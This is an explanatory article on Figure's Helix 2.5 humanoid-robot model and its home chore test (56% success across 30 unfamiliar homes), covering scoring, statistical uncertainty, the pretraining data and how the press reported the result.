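# Figure's Helix 2.5 and how far household humanoid robots are from sale

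## Figure, Helix and the terms used to describe home robots

Helix 2.5 is the neural network that controls Figure 03, a humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure. Figure released it on 17 September 2026 and reported that the robot had completed 56% of its chore trials in 30 homes it had never entered before. Earlier versions of Helix had learned from data gathered in the places where the robot would later work, so the result raised the question of whether such a robot could soon go on sale to households. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that the earlier approach would require new data collection and training for every household, which rules out selling a home robot to the public that way. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, wrote on X that the company had built Helix 2.5 to find out whether a humanoid could walk into an unfamiliar home and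 start work at once. A robot that can do so might still fail too often to be worth buying, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, judged 56% too low for everyday chores.

### The company and the robot

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and runs it from San Jose. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), he had earlier co-founded Vettery, a recruitment marketplace, and Archer Aviation, an electric air-taxi company, and he hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple to build Figure's robots. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025. Its first humanoid, Figure 01, appeared in 2023. Figure 02 worked in a car factory, and Figure 03, designed more for home use, followed in October 2025.

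A household humanoid is a robot with a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels, meant to do varied chores in a home. Figure 03 has legs. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives its height as 173 cm, while The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* gives 168 cm. Fox also reports that it weighs 61 kg, carries up to 20 kg, walks at up to 1.2 metres a second and operates for five hours on a charge.

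Much of the redesign went into the hands. Each palm has a camera that keeps an object in view when the arm is inside a cupboard and the head cameras are blocked. Fingertip sensors register forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, which helps the controller detect a slipping grip before the object falls. For home use, Figure padded the places where the joints could pinch someone, covered the body in washable textiles, and put charging coils in the feet so the robot can recharge by stepping onto a stand.

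Figure builds the robot in its own factory, BotQ, and rated the first production line there at up to 12,000 robots a year. Actual output has been much lower. In *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, Koetsier (2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had just built its 1,000th Figure 03, about thirteen months after unveiling the model, and had finished designing its successor, Figure 04. Households cannot yet buy either model. Adcock hopes, but does not promise, that robots will be able to do hours of chores in any home by about May 2027.

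### From camera images to joint movements

Robots like this use embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. The business press tends to call it "physical AI". Helix is a type of embodied AI called a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Engineers train the network on examples until it produces suitable movements from what the cameras show, rather than writing a program for each chore.

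A model large enough to interpret a cluttered kitchen and an English sentence is slow, but a hand closing on a glass needs new commands many times a second. Figure's *Helix*, the post that introduced the first version, describes earlier designs as either general or fast, but not both. Figure split the work between networks running at different rates. The first Helix had two, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third beneath them.

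Given the instruction "Carry the bowls to the counter", the slowest layer, System 2, processes the scene and the sentence and produces a string of numbers that encodes the goal. It does not plan footsteps or assign movements to each arm. In the first Helix, this layer was an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it updated the goal seven to nine times a second.

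System 1 receives that goal together with the raw signals from every sensor on the robot: head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joint position sensors. It sets a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second, or five times for each set of targets, adjusting for balance and contact. If System 2 still runs at the pace of the first Helix, System 1 issues about 22 to 29 sets of joint targets per goal update.

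System 0 is much smaller, at 10 million parameters. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement, which the company had first mapped onto the robot's joints. Figure varied the conditions across more than 200,000 simulated environments so that the controller would cope with real floors and loads. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

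Helix 02 is designed this way because walking and handling objects interfere with each other. Lifting a pan shifts the robot's balance, and a step forward changes what its hands can reach. Older systems avoided the problem by having the robot stop and steady itself before reaching for an object, then grasp it and walk again, whereas Helix 02 walks and handles objects at the same time. In Figure's demonstration video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. When its hands are full, it shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. The run shows that the design can work but gives little indication of how often it does, because Figure published no count of failed attempts with the video.

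### Three versions of Helix

The first Helix, in February 2025, controlled only the upper body, and Figure showed two robots using it to put away groceries together. Helix 02, in January 2026, extended control to the whole body. Figure used it first in a kitchen, then in a living room, and then in a bedroom, which two robots tidied in under two minutes. It also ran a logistics job for 200 hours. Figure trained these systems on data collected in the places where they would operate.

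Figure tried to drop that condition with Helix 2.5. Training for Helix 02 had started from a ready-made vision-language model. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned first from recordings of people, as Park (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. Park also notes that Figure made three separate controllers from that common base, one for each chore in its test, whereas the 2025 Helix had used a single set of weights for all its tasks. So the newest version transfers better between homes, but nobody has yet shown a single Helix 2.5 controller doing all three chores.

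### Why a home is harder than a factory

For comparison, Figure 02 spent a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. According to BMW figures cited by Salvador, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or a little over one a minute. The parts were rigid and the task stayed the same. BMW also adapted the building for the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

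Homes are not arranged for robots, and their floor plans differ. A bed may be low or high or stand against a wall, and things move between visits. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* lists what makes a living room difficult: objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and some jobs need both hands while others require the robot to free one first. A robot arm bolted to a table avoids most of these problems. A humanoid making a bed has to pull the duvet up on one side, then get to the other side through whatever space the owner has left.

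Software can plan a robot's grasp of a mug from a stored model because the mug keeps its shape, but a towel changes shape at every touch. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of objects like towels brittle and unreliable, which is why Helix goes straight from images to movements without building one.

Homes also have people, and often a dog or a toddler, with no partition between them and the robot. They move the objects it is working with and walk into its path. Even with foam over its joints, a 61 kg robot that loses its balance near a child poses a different kind of risk from one that drops a part inside a fenced cell.

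Roboticists call the ability to carry a skill into new conditions like these "generalization." *π0.5* (2025), from the rival robotics company Physical Intelligence, ranks it as the field's biggest challenge, above agility or dexterity. *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a general-purpose robot model, observes that most robot systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware used to train them.

### The missing data

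Pretraining is the first stage of training a model, on large and varied data, before training on a particular task. Language models got their breadth from pretraining on the enormous amount of text that people had already put on the internet. Robot developers have had no comparable data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* says there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors", and an ordinary video of someone folding a shirt does not record the joint angles or grip force that a robot would need to copy.

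The usual substitute is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. An operator steers the robot through a chore while it records its camera images and movements, and the network learns to reproduce the movements from the images. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of such recordings. A second AI model processed each clip and generated an instruction that might have led to it. Data collected this way fits the robot exactly, but each hour of it requires a robot and an operator, and most of it comes from rooms the company has access to.

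In 2025, Figure began Project Go-Big, a partnership with Brookfield, an asset manager with more than 100,000 homes, to collect first-person video of people doing ordinary tasks in Brookfield properties. Figure argued that human video should transfer more directly to a humanoid than to other machines, because a humanoid sees from roughly human height and moves with roughly human limbs. The first result was modest. After training on human video alone, with no robot demonstrations, a robot could find its way through a cluttered room on a command such as "go to the fridge", but the network output only how fast to move and turn. Using human video to teach a robot to do useful things with its fingers is much harder, since a robot's hand differs from a person's in shape, strength and sense of touch.

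Index, the larger successor, is Figure's dataset of recorded human behaviour, which it used to pretrain Helix 2.5. The company had tried buying data but found that vendors could not supply enough volume or variety. It therefore released a phone app that pays anyone to film themselves cooking, making beds or stocking shelves. At the public launch, Figure's *Introducing Index* reported more than 16 million uploaded videos from an effort spanning 108 countries, and $15 million in payments, or a little under a dollar a video. Thirty minutes of footage arrived every second, equivalent to 1,800 cameras filming continuously. At that rate, Index took in as many hours of data in about 17 minutes as the first Helix's whole training set contained.

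An hour of human video and an hour of teleoperation are not equally useful for training a robot, and not all of the uploaded footage is used. Automated filters remove poor footage, and analysts check samples for users trying to cheat the system. The software then discards clips too similar to ones it already holds, rebalances the rest so that common chores do not dominate, and adds written descriptions. Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours collected, and the number of environments matters most for a robot meant to work in strangers' homes.

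The collection had grown quickly by November 2026, when Koetsier reported 37.5 million videos and 81 minutes of new data a second, from 210,000 people a week. These are all the company's own counts, and more data alone does not guarantee a better robot.

After pretraining on Index, Figure still adds task-specific data, which is collected to teach one chore, such as folding towels. Figure hopes that a robot pretrained on a broad range of human activity will need less of this data, and that what it learns will also work in other people's houses.

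### What "zero-shot" and "success" mean in a home test

"Zero-shot" is the term most likely to mislead. For Helix 2.5, Figure uses it to mean that the robot works in a home and with objects absent from the task-specific data. The robot has still been trained on the chore itself, which a newcomer might not realise. For example, it has practised folding towels, but not with those towels or in that house. Figure made a bolder claim with the term in Project Go-Big, where it meant learning navigation, a simpler skill, with no robot data at all.

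The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole chore under the stated scoring rule. A robot that puts away every toy but one fails the trial. This is stricter than counting successful grasps. Comparing two companies' percentages requires knowing what each counted as finished.

An intervention is a person stepping in, on site or remotely, to stop, correct or help the robot. In teleoperation, one form of intervention, a remote worker takes over the controls for a difficult moment. A buyer may not mind who folded the laundry, but somebody has to pay the remote worker, who may also see into the buyer's bedroom through a camera. Salvador argues that anyone assessing a robot's autonomy or cost has to count such help.

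## Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had Figure 03 robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in them. Running Helix 2.5, the robots finished the whole chore in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. In another 420 trials, they ran a model that had the same training in each chore but no pretraining on Index, and finished the chore in 35, or 8%.

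Figure designed, ran and scored the test itself, but it published its rules and counts, and Adcock posted about four hours of video from the homes. Robotics entrepreneur Nikolai Ensslen, who criticized the result, credited the company for disclosing its success rates at all, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

### What the robots had not met before

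Figure collected no data in the 30 homes before the test. It obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately and checked that none of them appeared in the task-specific data. Park explains that Figure used an AI model to search for matches, and people then reviewed the results. *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), from another Chinese technology site, 爱范儿, reports that Figure kept each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces and changed nothing to suit the robot.

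The robots had already practised these chores elsewhere. For each chore, Figure fixed one checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, and used it in all 30 homes. It did not adjust the weights for a particular home or object, and it did not use results from the test to pick the checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint without those results matters because training produces many checkpoints that differ a little in skill. If a company tried ten of them in the homes and reported only the best result, that result would partly reflect luck.

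It is harder to say how new the chores were to the pretrained model. Figure reports that none of the three made up more than 1.90% of Index, so most of the pretraining data showed other activities. But even a small share of Index could be many hours of video. 爱范儿 puts uploads in early September at 35 minutes of video a second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At 1.9%, a single day's uploads would include roughly 950 hours of a chore, nearly twice the first Helix's entire training set. Even allowing for filtering and for the lower value of human video, Helix 2.5 had probably processed a lot of footage of people doing these chores. A common toy or supermarket towel from the test could also appear in Index, because the check for matches covered only the task-specific data.

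Figure chose chores that make a robot walk and handle objects in the same task. 华尔街见闻 points out that most research on generalization uses arms fixed to a table or wheeled robots that need clear floor space to turn.

Before each trial, staff scattered toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put towels down without controlling their direction or creases, and pulled the bedding out of place. The mess was different each time, so a robot could not succeed by replaying one memorised sequence of movements. Some messes were presumably harder than others, but Figure followed the same procedure for both models, so neither was deliberately given an easier start.

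### How Figure scored a trial

Figure gave no partial credit in its headline results. Park sets out the rules and copies the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Time allowed | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
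| Making a bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

A towel that the robot folded but did not get into the basket counted as a failure, and one failed towel meant the whole trial failed. Staff also ended the trial and recorded a failure if a person had to step in for safety or time ran out. In an appendix to its post, Figure also grades quality by the distance between a towel's corners after folding and, for the bed, by whether the bedding lies straight and within the top third of the mattress.

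A slow robot could still meet the time limits. The limit for four towels is 12 minutes, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch video, describes a run that took a little over five. If that pace is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours at normal speed, so the four-hour video must show only part of the testing.

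All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a chore, since an owner wants the whole floor clear. But it makes the percentages hard to compare, because a living-room trial has 13 to 15 chances to go wrong and a towel trial has four. If the robot has the same chance *p* of putting away each toy, independently of the others, it clears a room of 14 toys with probability *p*¹⁴. A result of 40% then implies that *p* is about 94%. The same calculation for towels, *p*⁴ = 62%, gives 89%. On this rough model, the robot was better at putting away one toy than at folding one towel, although toys produced the lowest score in the test.

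The model also suggests that Index had a smaller effect on each toy than on whole rooms. The 5% success rate on toys without pretraining implies a success rate of about 81% per toy. Pretraining would then have cut the failures per toy from about 19% to 6%, roughly a threefold reduction, while the number of fully tidied rooms rose eightfold. Real failures are not independent, however. One toy wedged behind a sofa can ruin a trial that was otherwise going well, and a safety stop ends the trial. The score also doesn't distinguish a robot that missed only the fifteenth toy from one that never picked up the first.

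### How precise the 56% is

For independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error on a success rate *p* from *n* trials is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 237 successes in 420 trials, the margin is just under 5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 52% to 61%. Each chore had 140 trials, so its margin is about 8 points. The low score for toys is therefore a real difference, but the gap between beds (67%) and towels (62%) could easily be chance.

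But the trials were not independent. Figure ran an average of 14 in each of the 30 homes, and trials in the same home shared the same bed, floor and lighting. If a bedroom is too cramped for the robot, it will probably fail there repeatedly, and the failures after the first add little information about unfamiliar homes in general.

Statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent trials would be as informative as the clustered ones. With *m* trials in each home and *n* in total, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). ρ measures how alike the results within a home are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. At ρ = 1, Figure's 420 trials would be equivalent to only 30 independent trials, one per home, and the margin of error would be 18 points. At ρ = 0.28, they would be equivalent to about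 90, with a margin of 10 points.

The counts by chore are not enough to calculate ρ. Adcock and Corey Lynch, who directs AI at Figure, announced that the robots had succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, 爱范儿 reports. This rules out the extreme case in which all trials in a home end alike, because the score would then have been 100%. But a robot that fails four times out of five in a home would still succeed at least once in 14 trials about 96% of the time. Some of the 30 homes may therefore have been very difficult for the robot, and a future buyer would want to know how many.

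These margins also apply only to the networks Figure tested, one checkpoint per chore. Training the same system again from different random starting weights could give a somewhat better or worse controller. The margins also don't account for how the homes were chosen, and thirty rentals in one part of California are not a random sample of where people live.

### What pretraining contributed

A score of 56% could mean that Helix 2.5 is good or that the test was easy. Figure ran a comparison that helps to tell which. For each chore, it trained two models on identical task-specific data, with the same network design, optimisation method and training settings, and tested both in the same way. One model started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained only on Index. Since nothing else differed, Figure attributes the whole gap in their performance to Index.

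The gap is 48 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the trials were independent. If they gave only as much information as 30 independent trials per model, the margin would be about 20 points, and the gap would still be far from zero. The gap also appears in all three chores, so an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain it. It is the strongest evidence in Figure's post, much stronger than the evidence for the exact value of 56%.

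The text of Figure's post gives the success rate without Index as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420, which is 8.3%. Park noticed this and used the chart's number. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but it explains why some accounts give 9% and others, such as IT之家's short Chinese news item *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), give 8%. It also changes the size of the improvement. Going from 9% to 56% is a rise of 522%, which 爱范儿 repeats, while the counts give about 577%.

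Both 爱范儿 and 智东西 report that the evaluation was blind. In a blind robot test, the people running or judging the trials do not know which model is in control, so they cannot favour one when they scatter the toys or decide whether a duvet is flat. Blinding is hard to maintain when one model fails more than nine times in ten, because anyone watching will soon guess which model is running. Strict completion rules help because they leave less to the judge's discretion.

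However, the model without Index was a weak baseline because it started from random weights. Few developers would now build a household robot that way, and Figure itself started Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model. The experiment shows that pretraining on Index is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on internet images and text or on a large collection of robot recordings. A third model, starting from the same kind of weights as Helix 02 and trained on the same chore data as the other two, would have helped to answer that.

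### Half the data of Helix 02

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor only loosely. It used a Helix 02 controller for the same behaviour, trained on data from the place where Figure evaluated it. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate across the 30 new homes with half as much task-specific data. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure described this as halving what it takes to specify a behaviour and widening its range of deployment thirtyfold.

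The halving is useful to know because each new chore needs its own recordings, but a ratio alone doesn't show how many hours of recording a fourth or fortieth chore would need. The "thirtyfold" improvement is 30 homes divided by one site. If Figure had rented 60 homes and scored the same, it could have called the improvement sixtyfold, although the robot would have been no more capable.

The two systems differed in several ways, including their starting weights, their pretraining data and where Figure collected the task-specific recordings. It is therefore less clear that Index produced the saving than that it produced the gain in success over the untrained weights.

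Helix 2.5 succeeded in 40% to 67% of trials, depending on the chore. If Helix 02 did about as well under similar scoring in a place it had trained in, it also failed at least about a third of the time. Unfamiliar surroundings would then explain only part of the 183 failures in Figure's test. Some of the remaining difficulty would come from the chores themselves, and exposure to new houses alone would not remove it.

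### Recovering from mistakes

A robot that has to handle 15 toys in a row will fumble some of them, so it has to recover from its mistakes to finish. In one tidying clip that 智东西 describes, the robot missed its grasp on the last object, changed its angle and tried again. In other trials it stepped back when it was badly placed, shifted its stance, or walked round to the other side of the bed to finish with the duvet. It did this without a person's help, since any safety intervention would have counted as a failure.

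The scoring rules favour a robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again, because a miss loses only time and a minute per toy is enough for several attempts. A controller that simply played back a learned movement would close the robot's hand on air and carry on as if it held the toy.

Figure regards recovery from mistakes as an important effect of pretraining on Index. This is plausible because people in ordinary video drop things, reach again and move their feet to get a better grip, whereas engineers often prefer clean demonstrations for teaching a robot. But the success rates cannot confirm it, because a model can finish more chores either by correcting more of its mistakes or by making fewer. Counting first-attempt misses and successful retries for the two models would show how much each effect contributed.

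### The scaling result

Figure also tested whether more human video would keep improving the robot. It trained four models of the same size on different subsets of Index. Each subset after the first was twice the size of the previous one and included all of it. Figure then trained all four models on the same task-specific data.

It then measured their action-prediction loss on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. The model predicts the robot's next movement from what the robot sensed at a given moment. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded movement, so lower is better. Every doubling of Index lowered the loss.

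The decline was regular enough to forecast. According to 极客公园, Figure used the first three models to predict the loss of the fourth before training it, and missed by 0.54% of the total change across the four. Language-model developers usually describe this kind of decline with the curve *L* = *E* + *A*/*D*^α, where *L* is the loss, *D* is the amount of data, *E* is the level the loss approaches as data increases, and *A* and α are constants. On this curve, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. For example, with invented numbers, if the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.0100 and the second by 0.0080, the third should lower it by 0.0064. The total fall would be 0.0244, and an error of 0.54% would be about 0.0001.

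Figure calls this the first scaling law for transfer from humans to a humanoid robot. 极客公园 notes that Generalist, a robotics start-up, made a related claim in 2025, when it reported that its GEN-0 model improved predictably with pretraining data, model size and computing power. Figure varied only the data, so it did not test whether a larger network would do better.

The forecast accurately predicted the model's loss. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, describes it as predicting "performance gains", which a reader could easily take to mean finished chores, but lower loss does not necessarily mean more finished chores.

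A model could lower its loss by improving at the easy parts of a chore and still fail at the hard parts, because loss is an average over many moments and most of them are easy. Small errors do no harm while an arm moves towards a towel, but the same errors cause failure when two fingers have to separate one layer of cloth from another.

Testing on held-out recordings also doesn't show how errors build up in a real home. However poor the model's last prediction was, it makes the next one from the recorded situation, whereas a robot in a living room has to continue from wherever its last movement left it. A slightly wrong step puts the next toy at an unusual angle, which makes the next movement harder to get right, and the robot may drift into situations that no recording covers. A robot can also have a higher loss without doing anything wrong, because there are many good ways to pick up a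 pillow and it may use a different one from the recording.

Finally, under this scoring, a small change in skill can produce a large or negligible change in success. In the simple model of 14 independent toys, raising the success rate per toy from 50% to 80% increases the share of fully tidied rooms from almost nothing to 4%. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases that share from 23% to 49%. Loss could therefore fall smoothly while the robot finishes hardly any chores for a long period, followed by a rapid climb in its completion rate. That climb could also level off if the last few failures have a cause that more video does not fix.

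The home test measured success rates at only two amounts of Index, none and the amount used to train Helix 2.5. Two results are too few to show how success changes with the amount of data. To forecast success, Figure would have to run the home test on models trained with each of the four amounts of data and score them under the same rules.

Figure is spending on the assumption that the trend will continue. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing power, and 爱范儿 reports that it plans to put more than $1 billion into data and computing over 12 months and to expand data collection a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, while the experiment covered three.

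### Homes, chores and conditions outside the test

The three chores are a small part of housework, and the test included no washing-up, cooking or cleaning of surfaces. Toys, towels and bedding are also less risky to handle than a wine glass, because a robot that drops one can usually pick it up and try again.

Staff prepared each scene and decided which chore came next. 智东西 reports that a person handed the robot its basket in the tidying clip. Testing one chore at a time does not measure whether the robot can notice a mess, find the basket and then move on to the bedroom, as an owner would want. The time limits per item add up to 4 minutes for a bed and at most 15 for a living room, so the test also provides little evidence of how a robot would perform over a whole day or a month in the same home.

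Figure rented the homes for the trials, and the robot did not have to work around a family using the sofa or a child taking toys back out of the basket. Figure says the conditions that varied included furniture, flooring and lighting. After watching the video, 极客公园's writer still thought the places looked much like 30 well-lit show homes. Both descriptions can be accurate, because rentals differ in layout but have far less clutter than a home someone has lived in for ten years.

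The success rate also treats very different failures the same way. A trial counts as failed whether the robot runs out of time with one towel left or a person has to stop it before it hurts someone. The number of safety stops would be at least as informative as the number of finished beds to anyone considering having the robot in their home.

No outside group has repeated the test. An independent tester could choose the homes without Figure's involvement, bring its own towels and toys, and report the result of every trial, including the home and the cause of any failure. That would address most of the doubts about how well the 56% result applies to homes other than these 30 rentals, without requiring Figure to reveal how Helix 2.5 works.

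Figure says in its post that general-purpose humanoids remain unsolved, 华尔街见闻 reports, and describes Helix 2.5 as first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places without relearning them each time. The comparison with and without Index supports that narrower claim for three chores. Adcock concluded in the launch video that "It's time to scale up."

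## How the press reported the result

Adcock announced Helix 2.5 on X at 18:45 UTC on 17 September 2026, and a Chinese newswire published a report within seven hours. Journalists worked from Figure's post, chart and videos because nobody outside the company had tested the robot. Every success rate in the coverage therefore comes from Figure, and repeating the 56% rate in more articles adds no evidence for it. Comparing the articles shows how journalists framed the result and where they made mistakes, but not how good the robot is.

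The comparison covers about a dozen articles, mostly from technology and finance sites. National newspapers and broadcasters may have reported the result differently, so these articles can't show how the press worldwide balanced praise and caution.

Only some of the articles reported both that robots are making rapid progress and that home robots are still distant, although that is a common summary of such coverage. In two of the articles that reported both, the caution about home robots came from Figure.

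### Headlines in September and October

The earliest report came from 财联社, a Chinese financial newswire, at 09:28 Beijing time on 18 September. 东方财富网's *具身智能短板补齐？* (2026) carries it under a headline that translates roughly as "Embodied AI's weak spot fixed?", followed by the claim that the robot can "do housework autonomously". IT之家's report, which appeared on the Chinese portal ifeng 43 minutes later, had the same phrase in its headline. The sentence giving the success rates is also identical in both reports apart from the spacing, so either one newsroom copied the other or both used the same Chinese text. That sentence describes the results as "measured data" but omits that Figure measured them.

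The same morning, the Russian technology site iXBT published *Гуманоидный робот впервые заходит в незнакомый дом и сразу начинает работать* ("Humanoid robot enters an unfamiliar home for the first time and immediately starts working"; Jin, 2026). The most enthusiastic headline was in Persian. Gooya News' *باورنکردنی اما واقعی؛ رباتی که وارد خانه شما می‌شود، محیط را می‌فهمد* (2026) opens with "Unbelievable but real" and describes a robot that enters "your home", although readers could not buy one.

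Two longer accounts appeared later that day. Tencent Technology's article, which 华尔街见闻 republished, presented the test as a housework exam that the robot took in one home after another. The Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab published *Зашел, огляделся, навёл порядок* ("Came in, looked around, tidied up", 2026).

On 21 September, the French site Rotek published *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* ("This robot did the housework in dozens of homes") (Bernard, 2026). The headline added that everything had "(almost)" gone well. On 25 September, Russia's TechInsider published *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах* (Gubailovsky, 2026), about humanoids learning to clean in unfamiliar homes.

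In early October, Salvador covered the result for Market Business News as part of a longer article on robots in factories and homes. Fox wrote about it for the site Future Timeline six days later.

| Outlet or writer | Date | Success with Index | Success without Index | Explained that the robot had practised the chores | Source of any caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 东方财富网 | 18 September | 56% | 8% | Inaccurately | None |
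| IT之家 | 18 September | 56% | 8% | In passing | None |
| Jin | 18 September | Not given | Not given | No | None |
| Gooya News | 18 September | Not given | Not given | No | Figure |
| 华尔街见闻 | 18 September | 56% | 9% | Yes | Mostly Figure |
| SecurityLab | 18 September | 56% | 9% | Yes | The outlet |
| Bernard | 21 September | 56% | Not given | No | The writer |
| Gubailovsky | 25 September | 56% | 9% | In passing | The writer |
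| Salvador | 2 October | 56% | 9% | Yes | The writer and Figure |
| Fox | 8 October | 56% | 8% | In passing | None |

### The missing and mismatched numbers

Some reports gave 8% and others 9% because the text and the chart in Figure's own post don't match. Leaving numbers out did more harm than this discrepancy. Bernard reported 237 successes in 420 trials and said Figure considered this an encouraging improvement, but did not give the success rate without Index, so readers of that article could not tell what the robot had improved on or by how much.

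Jin and Gooya News reported that the robot could notice and correct its mistakes, but neither gave a success rate. Gooya News called this ability perhaps the most astonishing part of Helix 2.5 and wrote that, until a few years ago, such behaviour had looked more like science fiction than a real experiment. The robot failed in 183 of the 420 trials, and without a failure rate, the description of it correcting its mistakes suggests that it eventually succeeds.

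Bernard's headline has a similar problem, even though the article gives the count. A subheading describes the 30 homes as cleaned "almost without a hitch", although 44% of the trials failed. The text below it describes the result much better, as far from perfect.

### What readers learned about "zero-shot"

Adcock's first post described the robots as doing tasks "without any new training". That is accurate only because of the word "new", since Figure had already trained the robots in all three chores elsewhere. If an article leaves out this earlier training, readers might expect the robot to do the ironing next week, when Figure would probably have to collect ironing data first.

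Tencent Technology gave the fullest explanation in the general press. It said that "zero-shot" applied mainly to the homes and objects, and that Figure had adapted the model to each chore with data from other places. SecurityLab made the same point, writing that the test showed a robot transferring skills it had already mastered rather than inventing a way to do something new. On a Korean developer forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* warned on 27 September against thinking that a model with no training in housework had suddenly done all of it. Salvador noted in one sentence that the robots had received task-specific training elsewhere but none in the test homes.

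Other accounts blurred or lost the distinction between the broad first stage of training and the separate teaching of each chore. The 财联社 report says Figure used Index to pretrain the three chores, which merges the two. Bernard wrote that Figure wanted to give the robot a general understanding of movements and objects instead of teaching it each action separately. That may be the company's long-term aim, but in this experiment Figure taught the chores separately.

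Gooya News correctly reported that the robot had no training specific to the test homes. It did not mention any other training, so a reader could easily assume there had been none.

### Where the caution came from

SecurityLab was the most critical of the first day's reports, though a reader could have reached all of its points from Figure's own post. It called the 56% success rate an internal evaluation, noting that Figure had set the criteria, run the trials and published the demonstration material, and that no one had independently reproduced the result. It added that nearly half the attempts still failed, and that it was unclear whether more data would make the robot work reliably outside prepared scenes.

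Salvador reached a similar judgement two weeks later, seeing progress in adapting to new surroundings but "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work". The article added only afterwards that Figure itself did not consider general humanoid robotics solved.

Most of the caution in the Tencent Technology and Gooya News articles came from Figure itself. Tencent Technology reported it near the end, then closed by predicting that robots would learn from people first and go on to thousands of households. It added one limit of its own, that Figure's scaling experiment had not tested bigger models. Gooya News reported Figure as saying that an all-purpose humanoid was still a long way off, which is stronger than the statement in other accounts that the problem is not solved. In the same sentence, it reported that a robot able to enter an unknown home and get to work was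 no longer only science fiction.

A company's caution about its own product is a poor substitute for scrutiny by journalists. Figure's statement is about general-purpose humanoids, which almost nobody thinks anyone has achieved. A buyer would care more about whether this robot can reliably make a bed, and who checked the score. Figure's modesty about the larger goal can also lead readers to trust the narrower claim more than the evidence justifies.

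Gubailovsky judged Helix 2.5 by the "coffee test" that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. A robot passes if it can enter a random home, find the kitchen and the coffee machine, work out how to use the machine and make a cup of coffee. Gubailovsky credited Helix 2.5 with only the first stage, acting in an unfamiliar place, because the robot carried out chores chosen in advance and did not have to find an appliance or work out how to use it. The comparison shows how much Figure's staff decided for the robot, but the 56% is not a partial score on the coffee test because making coffee was not one of the chores.

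The common summary therefore fits SecurityLab, Salvador and Gubailovsky well. It is a looser fit for Bernard, who wrote that such models were developing quickly and that the result was far from perfect. The 财联社 report, IT之家 and Jin reported only the progress. Fox nearly did the same, ending with Figure's hope that humanoids would "eventually" arrive in ordinary homes and start useful work with little or no extra training.

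Even where the summary fits, "distant" is misleading if it suggests a length of time. SecurityLab and Salvador described a robot that failed too often, but neither estimated how long the problem would take to fix. Both articles are consistent with a usable home robot arriving in two years or in twenty.

Some reports may have lacked caution because they were written quickly. 财联社, IT之家 and iXBT all published within 13 hours of Adcock's post without a caveat, whereas SecurityLab published after about 25 hours. But Fox had three weeks and added no criticism, so more time did not always lead to a more sceptical article.

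### Who else journalists quoted

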